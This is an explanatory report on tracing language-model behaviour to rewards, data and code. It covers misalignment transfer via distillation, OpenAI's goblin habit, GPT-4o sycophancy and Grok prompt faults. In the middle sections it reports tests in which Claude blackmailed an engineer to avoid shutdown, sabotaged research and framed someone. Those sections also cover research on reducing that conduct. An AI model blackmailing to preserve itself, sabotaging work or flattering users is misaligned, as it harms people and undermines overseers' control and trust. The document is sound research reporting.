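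The proof covers only one small step near the shared starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, but real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the student's updates in the digit experiment continued to point weakly in the direction of the trait throughout training. This contributed to the student learning the trait.

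### How robust subliminal learning is

In language models the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and on the prompt. A preference for cats transferred best with a small adapter and a preference for eagles with a larger one, and neither transferred when the researchers trained all the weights. One student of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 per cent when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13 per cent when there was no system prompt. Switching off the adapter at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt removed most of the effect.

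Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, because they produced it in Pythia-160M while training all the weights. They also found that a shared starting point for teacher and student makes a very large difference but is not strictly necessary. With identical models, 97 per cent of the students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among these was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19 per cent beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. These results are compatible with the proof, which shows only that a shared start is enough.

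Tang and colleagues also identified part of what carries the trait. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived, but in OLMo models only 5 to 36 per cent did. Someone who knew what to look for could find a clue in those frequencies, but they could not connect it to an animal without already having the model.

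On-policy distillation, as in DeepSeek-V4, may matter more to developers. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. Askin and colleagues tested a simple version with harmful teachers and harmless prompts. On average, 83 per cent of the teachers' answers were misaligned. The students' rate rose from 7 to 67 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when they trained on filtered text from the teacher. In a similar experiment with another model, removing every misaligned response that the student wrote during training did not prevent the misalignment from transferring.

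The student's behaviour depended much more on which teacher supplied the probabilities than on which model had written the text. In one comparison, a teacher trained to give harmful medical tutoring produced students that gave misaligned answers 52 to 53 per cent of the time, whichever of two models had written the responses. With a teacher trained to give harmful summaries about sports, the figures were 13 and 16 per cent. A developer tracing such a trait would learn more from a record of the teacher models than from the training text. The text still affected how much of the trait the students acquired. When they trained on maths problems instead of general requests, their misalignment rate after on-policy distillation was 25 per cent.

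## How developers trace behaviour to rewards, data and code

Developers can investigate a chatbot's odd behaviour using records that outsiders rarely see. They can look up what reward a response received, search the training data for a word and compare one release with the next. But they seldom retrain a large model to test a suspected cause, so the evidence for a published explanation can range from a controlled experiment to an informed guess.

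### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The model used the words in metaphors, and the increase caused little concern at the time.

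The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", which came with a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

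The system prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. In reinforcement learning a model writes several responses to the same task. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the investigators compared responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to give higher scores to responses that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited.

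OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins to other users. The investigators tracked the words during training and found that mentions without the Nerdy prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if training had doubled the rate with the prompt from 4 to 8 mentions per hundred responses, a rate of 0.05 without it would also have roughly doubled, to about 0.1.

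The habit could also pass from one stage of training to another, because developers reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward encourages playful responses, some of which mention goblins, and fine-tuning on those responses makes the model more likely to mention goblins again.

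OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt against mentioning the creatures, and published a command for users who wanted the mentions back.

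The comparison of responses to the same task is good evidence that the reward favoured these words. The parallel rise is weaker evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training, because something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would settle the matter, but OpenAI does not report such a test. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after the company retired the personality, but removing a prompt that encourages playfulness would have reduced them somewhat whatever the original cause.

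OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured goblins or how it calculated the scores. If a second model did the scoring, an investigator would have to search that model's training data too, to find out why it associated goblins with nerdiness.

### Blackmail in tests of Claude

Developers can't search a dataset for a willingness to commit blackmail the way they can count uses of the word "goblin". In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model learns from company emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair.

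Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic investigated this behaviour in Claude 4. They considered three hypotheses:

- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Claude had picked up the behaviour from other training, such as training to improve its abilities.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

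Claude 4's developers now think the model's behaviour in the tests was largely caused by a difference between the tests and its safety training. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model was using tools such as email by itself.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave it a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude, and that under another name the model behaved more like the AIs in its pretraining text. However, it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

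The researchers then tried to change what the model expected of AIs in general. They took a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and trained it on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. After both had the same chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a model that was not trained on the stories. In a larger experiment that combined stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

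Demonstrations of good behaviour also helped, but their quality mattered a great deal. The figures below are averages over three tests of Claude Sonnet 4, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
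| Nearly three times as much of the same kind of data | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of careful advice to users with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

These experiments are strong evidence about what reduces the behaviour, but weaker evidence about where it came from. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they did not remove science fiction from the pretraining data and retrain. Good stories might have helped even if the blackmail had another source. The advice data worked at least as well, although it contained no stories and its dilemmas were faced by users rather than the AI.

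Their case against the other two hypotheses is also open to objection. They argue that reinforcement learning should have made the model worse if it had caused the problem, whereas alignment improved in their experiment. But that run used only training tasks that target harmlessness, so it provides little evidence on whether training on other tasks, such as coding, contributed. Better evidence for the gap comes from an experiment in which they added tool descriptions to the chat-based safety training. The model improved faster on the tests, even though it never needed the tools.

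A model can pick up material from stories about bad AIs. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions that Anthropic traced some of Claude's hallucinations in 2025 to datasets containing such fictional scenarios. But repeating details from a story is a much smaller effect than acting like its villain.

### Removing talk of AI from pretraining

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that the blackmail investigation lacked. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, which removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The third and fourth got the ordinary text with about 1 per cent synthetic documents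 added, which showed AIs behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

The researchers then described high-stakes situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between two actions. They based some questions on articles and others on textbooks. The synthetic documents covered the situations from the articles, so the textbook questions are a better test of whether the effect extends to other situations.

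| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI clearly made a difference, but the filter removed science fiction, news and safety research together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The model trained without this text still chose the misaligned action in 31 per cent of the article questions. Adding documents about bad AIs had no effect on the answers to the textbook questions.

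After all four models went through the same post-training, the one trained on extra documents about bad AIs was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that learned it early, but they mention other ways of adding such documents that did cause a lasting increase in misalignment. The benefit of documents about good AIs was more consistent. When a system prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

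*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews other research on adding documents between pretraining and post-training, and reports mixed results. One study it describes found weaker effects when the model had to resist active pressure. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail is plausible, and there is now controlled evidence that text about AI can affect how a model behaves. But choosing between two written answers is a much simpler task than running an email account, and "we believe" is about as strongly as anyone can claim that science fiction taught Claude 4 to blackmail people.

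### Faults in software and prompts

Sometimes the cause of a behaviour is the system prompt rather than the training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a question about a baseball player's statistics and went on to talk about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours. According to The Decoder (2025), system prompts for Grok have since appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders can check them for such instructions.

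Two months later Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI found that a software update, live for 16 hours, had added deprecated instructions to the chatbot's prompt (statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what changes. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the findings, which were posted on Grok's account. The instructions xAI identified included one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

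In an apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause, an update, as "independent of the underlying language model". This is only partly right. The update explains why Grok changed on that day, but none of the instructions xAI identified mentions Hitler. A different model with the same instructions might only have been rude, so Grok's weights must be part of the explanation too.

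The software that runs a model can also change its behaviour, even when the weights and prompt stay the same. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs intermittently made Claude's responses worse. According to Anthropic's findings, covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The others were a misconfiguration of the processors and a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the hardware. Anthropic announced fixes for all three on 12 September and closed the incident five days later, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

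These cases are easier to settle because the old prompt or program still exists, so developers can run both versions on the same questions within minutes. If the bad behaviour appears with the new version and disappears when they restore the old one, the change caused it. To test a suspected piece of pretraining data in the same way, they would first have to train another model without it.

Reproducing the fault can still be hard. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company explains why its coding tool, Claude Code, seemed to get worse in March and April 2026. It had made three changes at different times, which affected different groups of users:

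- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, so that users would not have to wait as long. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug in a feature for resuming idle sessions. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but kept deleting it on every turn. Claude then continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive.
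- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. It removed the instruction four days later.

To people outside Anthropic, the combination looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic's staff did not notice the deletion bug at first, partly because an unrelated experiment hid it in most of their sessions. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

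The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic noticed the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent. A drop this small is easy to miss because sampling makes results vary between runs. If a model's success rate falls from 70 to 67 per cent, a tester needs nearly 4,000 independent attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance.

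### The sycophantic GPT-4o

Rolling back an update can show that it caused a problem, but not which part was responsible. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

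OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term user feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but together they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy.

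The best-known suspected cause of the sycophancy is a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not report training versions of the model without each change, which would have been a lot of work. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, and ten in 1,024.

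OpenAI's usual tests had also looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, and it decided to release the model.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's training, but they can study sycophancy in models whose data are public. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent of the time after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO).

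DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For each pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)} \right] \right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from whatever distinguishes the two.

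In about half of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one in the researchers' test. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 only on these pairs, it gave in to 35 per cent of the challenges. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

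Examples of sycophancy in the data can't explain this. Only 4 per cent of the conversations in the preference dataset had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in 11 of these, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer to please the user. A language model used as a judge also found that, in general, the chosen responses agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones did (5.9 against 6.4 per cent).

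Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. Larger teachers were often both more sycophantic and more capable, so this correlation can't fully separate the effect of sycophancy from that of a general gap in ability. The experiment with swapped labels has the same limitation, since it reversed every difference between the teachers at once, but it does establish that the choice of teachers made a very large difference. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast between the teachers mattered too.

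The researchers also tried to find a smaller set of pairs responsible for the behaviour. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy. Another method selected 25,000 pairs that were supposed to be especially sycophantic, but training on them with OLMo 3's usual settings had no more effect than training on 25,000 random ones. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect. The same kind of redundancy makes a repeated fact hard to trace, but here no pair displays the behaviour. A developer could fix the problem by choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, but probably not by removing individual pairs.

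### When a probe finds the examples

The attribution method that failed on sycophancy had worked well on another behaviour. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri introduced it in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* in 2026. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when those requests came with an instruction about style or length. One example is a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words.

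Their method starts with prompts that the model answered differently before and after DPO. The researchers run both answers through the earlier version of the model, average the activations for each answer and subtract one average from the other. The mean of these differences over many prompts is the probe, a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They then do the same subtraction for the two responses in each training pair and rank the pairs by how closely the result aligns with the probe. Kowal and colleagues' vector filter is similar, but it looks for a trait such as "evil" instead of a difference between two versions of a model.

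The highest-ranked pairs often looked mislabelled. The prompt asked for something offensive, the chosen response complied and the rejected response refused. Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating the DPO stage:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
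| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

This is strong evidence because the researchers retrained the model and compared it with a baseline trained on the unchanged data. Ranking the pairs with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. Both alternatives reduced the harmful behaviour less than the probe did when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but more when they removed the smallest number of pairs.

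The probe probably succeeded here because some pairs displayed the behaviour they taught. When the cause is a slight difference between two teachers, spread over most of the data, there may be no small set of pairs for the probe to find. Even here, removing all the pairs from four source models worked better than removing the individual pairs that looked most harmful.

### When a model generates its own training data

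Preference data of this kind exist before training starts, so a developer can remove a pair and leave the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during training, so removing one early rollout could change every later one.

A simple model of the goblin reward shows how this feeds on itself. Suppose a response either mentions a goblin, with probability p, or doesn't, and that a mention earns an extra reward d. Let s be the log-odds of a mention, log(p/(1 − p)), which training adjusts. The average reward then rises with s at the rate

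$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]}{ds} = p(1-p)\,d$$

When only 1 per cent of responses mention a goblin, the push towards more goblins is 0.0099d. At 10 per cent it is 0.09d, about nine times as strong, because more of the scored responses mention one. A few chance mentions early in training can therefore lead to many later ones. Counting only each rollout's effect on the next update would understate the importance of early rollouts.

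Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended influence functions to cover both effects. Let Δ be the change in the weights that results from removing one rollout. A later update turns it into

$$\Delta_{\text{after}} = (I - \eta H)\,\Delta_{\text{before}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}$$

The first term carries the change through the update on the existing data, as methods that follow an ordinary training run do. The second term accounts for the different rollouts that the changed model would generate in that round. The table B depends on how sensitive each rollout's probability is to the weights and how strongly that rollout moves the weights.

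Surprisingly, the second term made almost no difference in their tests with two simulated walking robots. They evaluated predictions with the linear datamodeling score, which compares them with the results of retraining. For one robot the score was 0.191 without the second term and 0.192 with it, and for the other it was 0.218 either way. TracIn scored 0.055 and 0.138. The small effect of the second term is encouraging for developers because the first term is simpler to compute, but the tests covered only two consecutive rounds of training. The researchers also proved a limit on the second effect over many rounds, assuming the step size shrinks during training. Neither result covers the case where a company reuses rollouts as fine-tuning data for its next model, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

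Whether an action appears harmful or beneficial also depends on the period over which its effect is measured. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some actions that looked harmful after one round of training turned out to be beneficial in the long run.

### A planted habit and its rollouts

Researchers can test attribution methods for reinforcement learning by giving a model a habit whose cause they know. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, half of the rollouts could receive a bonus for containing "QZXBT". A good attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

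In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without these rollouts, and the rate of the habit fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

BehaviorTrace, the testing software that Nautiyal released, compares attribution methods with a control that ranks training steps only by gradient size, without using any information about "QZXBT". The table shows the percentage of correct rollouts among those each method ranked highest, in three runs with different random seeds.

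| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| TracIn | 40.2 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| A version of TRAK | 39.9 | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| Gradient size only | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

All the methods did more than four times as well as chance, which would look impressive without the control. The control did as well because of how the training works. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the software scores each one relative to the others:

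$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If all four rewards are 0, every response scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If one response gets the bonus of 8, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58 each. The bonus therefore made some steps produce large gradients, and any method that is sensitive to gradient size finds those steps. Within the period when the bonus was active, every method performed close to chance. The software had stored only one combined gradient per step, which made it impossible to distinguish the rollouts within a step.

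The logs had not kept the text of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal then used a new set of responses and computed a separate gradient for each. The test measured how often a method ranked a response containing "QZXBT" above one without it, and a random ranking would score 0.5. By this stage 82 to 93 per cent of the responses contained the word, so responses without it were improbable. Ranking the responses by the probability the model gave them did at least as well as every gradient method.

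After Nautiyal corrected for this, the direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74, so neither measure was consistently better. When Nautiyal generated a fresh set of responses from the second model, the score for direction dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely distinguishable from chance. An investigator with only one set of responses could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't, depending on the set. The habit itself also varied between the three models, which said "QZXBT" in response to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts despite identical settings.

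These results come from one small model with an artificial habit, and larger models may behave differently. Nautiyal did find a more consistent signal in the gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens themselves, which pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. The many other tokens in a whole response seem to obscure this signal. Scoring individual tokens might therefore help trace a verbal habit such as the goblins. Nautiyal leaves open whether this would work for sycophancy, which may be spread over an entire response.

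## Abilities that appear as models grow

Developers who want to trace a model's habit, such as mentioning goblins often, can look for the reward or the examples that encouraged it. They have more trouble knowing where to look when a new model can do something that its smaller predecessors could not. The new model usually has more parameters, different training text and different post-training, and the ability may depend on one or more of these differences. Developers can often predict how much a larger model's average loss will improve, but they are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do.

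### What a scaling law predicts

Before committing months of computing time to a large model, developers train a series of small ones and extrapolate. Loss falls so regularly with size and data that a short formula, called a scaling law, fits it well. Researchers at DeepMind published a well-known version in 2022:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constants depend on the text and the network's design, and other researchers have since refitted them. The first term is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

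For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and only a few tokens depend on any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum, and the model learns to add, so that the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 0.001 to nearly 1. The loss on those tokens falls by 6.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0007. A fall from 1.94 to 1.81 could include well over a hundred such gains, and the formula does not identify any of them because it has no terms for particular abilities such as arithmetic, chess or French.

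Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be overall after pretraining. But when OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which specific capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

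Forecasts of scores on individual tests often fail too. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data on how these scores change with scale. They found a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

### Whether the jumps are real

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced a narrow sense of "emergent" and applied it to tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. Small models did no better than chance on these tasks, but performance rose sharply once models were large enough.

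Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
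| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, the largest improvement in the table, adds only 11 percentage points to the score for whole answers, while the much smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 25. Short tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has about a 91 per cent chance of getting no answers right on a test of 100 questions, so it usually scores the same as a model that has learned nothing about the task.

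This accounts for many of the reported jumps, and it gives developers a better measure to track than the number of correct answers. The jumps still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is of little use to an accountant. They are also still hard to forecast. A developer who expects a per-token accuracy of 0.90 and gets 0.95 will have underestimated the final score by 25 points.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites studies that found some abilities improve sharply even when measured with smooth scores. The review also describes research that relates abilities to pretraining loss instead of model size. In this account, a model performs at chance on a difficult task until its loss falls below a certain level. A small model with a lot of training and a larger one with less could therefore acquire the ability at about the same loss.

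If such thresholds are reliable, they only partly solve the problem. Developers can use a scaling law to estimate when a model will reach a loss of 1.81, but someone has to train a model past that threshold to find out that the ability appears there.

### The same training, with and without the ability

Charts of ability against size usually show one training run for each size, because large runs are too expensive to repeat. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated small runs hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

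In one experiment, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, the networks wrote their answers backwards and were given hints marking each digit's position. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, although all had the same design and data.

The shape of the whole chart could depend on which group a network fell into. In a similar counting experiment, one seed produced a sudden jump as the networks grew, while another produced fairly steady improvement. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain network size, but the share of successful runs had mostly been rising gradually.

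Suppose that 30 per cent of training runs produce a model with a certain ability at one size and 60 per cent do at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 42 per cent chance of finding the ability only in the larger one and reporting a jump, and a 12 per cent chance of finding it only in the smaller one.

Networks with a single layer never learned to do the longer sums, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them, although they added shorter numbers perfectly. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who did only one run at each size could easily mistake the size at which success becomes common for the smallest size at which it is possible.

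The researchers also tested whether the two groups were an artifact of the scoring. They replaced the count of correct answers with a measure that changes smoothly, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found the two groups.

Pretraining a language model hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. They replaced two parts near its output with random numbers, then continued training on mixtures of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

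When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero while the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. When the share of exam questions was above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around 25 per cent or better. A version of Qwen three times as large reached that level in every run when exam questions made up only 10 per cent of the mixture.

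The better group had mainly learned to answer in the right format, a modest ability, since a model that scores zero on a multiple-choice exam is not choosing any of the options. Most of each network had also kept its original pretraining. Full pretraining from different random weights might produce more or less variation, but no developer is likely to test this by training a trillion-parameter model 80 times.

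An experiment by Summers and Dinneen, cited by Havlík, also suggests that chance matters. Changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as replacing all the starting weights. But such a change need not affect every ability, since two models can differ in many details and both be able to add.

When chance affects whether a model acquires an ability, retraining is a weaker test of what caused it. Suppose a developer removes some documents, retrains the model and finds that the ability has gone. If only 60 per cent of models trained on the full data acquire the ability, this would happen 40 per cent of the time even if the documents made no difference. Five retrained models would all lack the ability by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, but the developer would have to train all five.

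### What changes inside the network

In a few cases, researchers have found the internal change behind a sudden improvement. The best-known case in language models is the induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another, and an induction head is one that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text.

Suppose an article about the Eiffel Tower mentions Gustave Eiffel and later repeats "Gustave". An attention head in an early layer has already added information about the preceding token to the activations at each position, so the activations at "Eiffel" show that "Gustave" came just before. The induction head, in a later layer, matches the second "Gustave" with this information and raises the probability the model assigns to "Eiffel" as the next token. The same mechanism works for an invented name that is not in the training data.

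A 2022 study of 34 models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, summarised by Kendiukhov, found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as its induction heads formed. Single-layer models did not show this change, because an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer.

The researchers measured the change by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the beginning. This difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as near the beginning.

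Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models. For example, when they altered the design so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier. Their evidence for larger models was mostly that the two changes coincided. Small and large models also both show this jump during training, so the finding doesn't explain why a large model can solve a problem that a medium-sized one can't. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro formed its induction heads after the same number of tokens, it had them within the first 0.02 per cent of its pretraining.

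A model can also improve suddenly after a long, gradual change that test scores don't show. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest for thousands of training steps, then quickly learned to solve nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

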